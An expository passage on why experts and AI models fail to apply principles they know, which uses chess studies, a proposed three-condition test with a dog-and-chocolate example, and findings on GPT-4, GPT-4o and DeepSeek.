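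Experts sometimes use a familiar method without checking for a better one. In *Inflexibility of Experts – Reality or Myth?*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) gave chess players positions with a familiar winning method and a shorter, less familiar one. When the familiar method was available, experts performed like players about three standard deviations weaker. The strongest players were the least affected, which is the opposite of what Chen and colleagues claimed about models and medical diagnoses.

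*Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (2008), a related study by the same researchers, tracked expert chess players' eye movements. The players said they were searching for a better solution but kept looking at the squares that mattered for the one they had already found. Like Claude's account of how it did addition, their description of their own thinking was plausible and perhaps sincere, but wrong.

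### Three causes of the same wrong answer

A model that misjudges an unusual case may lack the principle, may have it and not apply it, or may apply it only when prompted. The earlier chocolate example can distinguish these possibilities. First, an experimenter asks whether a terrier that ate white chocolate is at risk of theobromine poisoning, then asks the same about dark chocolate. Next, the experimenter asks separate questions about the principle, such as which ingredient poisons dogs and how much of it white chocolate contains. Finally, the experimenter repeats the original pair with a general reminder to check whether anything makes the usual answer wrong.

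| The model | Original pair | Separate questions | Pair with a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| lacks the principle | fails | fails | fails |
| has it but doesn't apply it | fails | passes | fails |
| applies it only when prompted | fails | passes | passes |
| applies it without prompting | passes | passes | passes |

The reminder must not mention white chocolate or theobromine, or it will supply the principle instead of prompting the model to use it. It must also accompany both cases, because a reminder that made the model answer "not at risk" more often would correct its white chocolate answer but make its dark chocolate answer wrong. That result would show only that the model's threshold for reporting a risk had risen.

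The DeepSeek model that Liu and Gao tested on code comes closest to the second row. It could refute most false notes when asked separately, but instructions to check them didn't reliably help. GPT-4's improvement in base 9 after 16 worked examples looks like the third row, although worked examples can also teach a procedure as well as prompt a model to use one it already knows.

In *Judge AI*, GPT-4o also showed knowledge of judicial philosophies that it did not use when deciding a case. Posner and Saran had it read a famous article by Lon Fuller, in which five fictional judges with different philosophies decide the same murder case. They then asked it how each judge would rule on the war crimes appeal when the defendant was sympathetic and precedent supported conviction. GPT-4o predicted that two would uphold the conviction, two would reverse it and one would not decide. But when it decided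 the appeal itself under each philosophy, it upheld the conviction every time. As a legal realist, it gave policy reasons for the result that precedent already required. A realist could reach that result in good faith, so this is weaker evidence of a gap between knowledge and use than a failure on a case with one right answer would be.

GPT-4.1's errors in Wyoming cases would be easier to classify, because the experimenters would only need to ask it which state's law a Wyoming court applies after a car accident. If it named the state where both people live, it would lack the principle, or at least have misread the sources in the prompt. If it named the state where the accident happened, they could repeat the case with a reminder to check the court's own rule.
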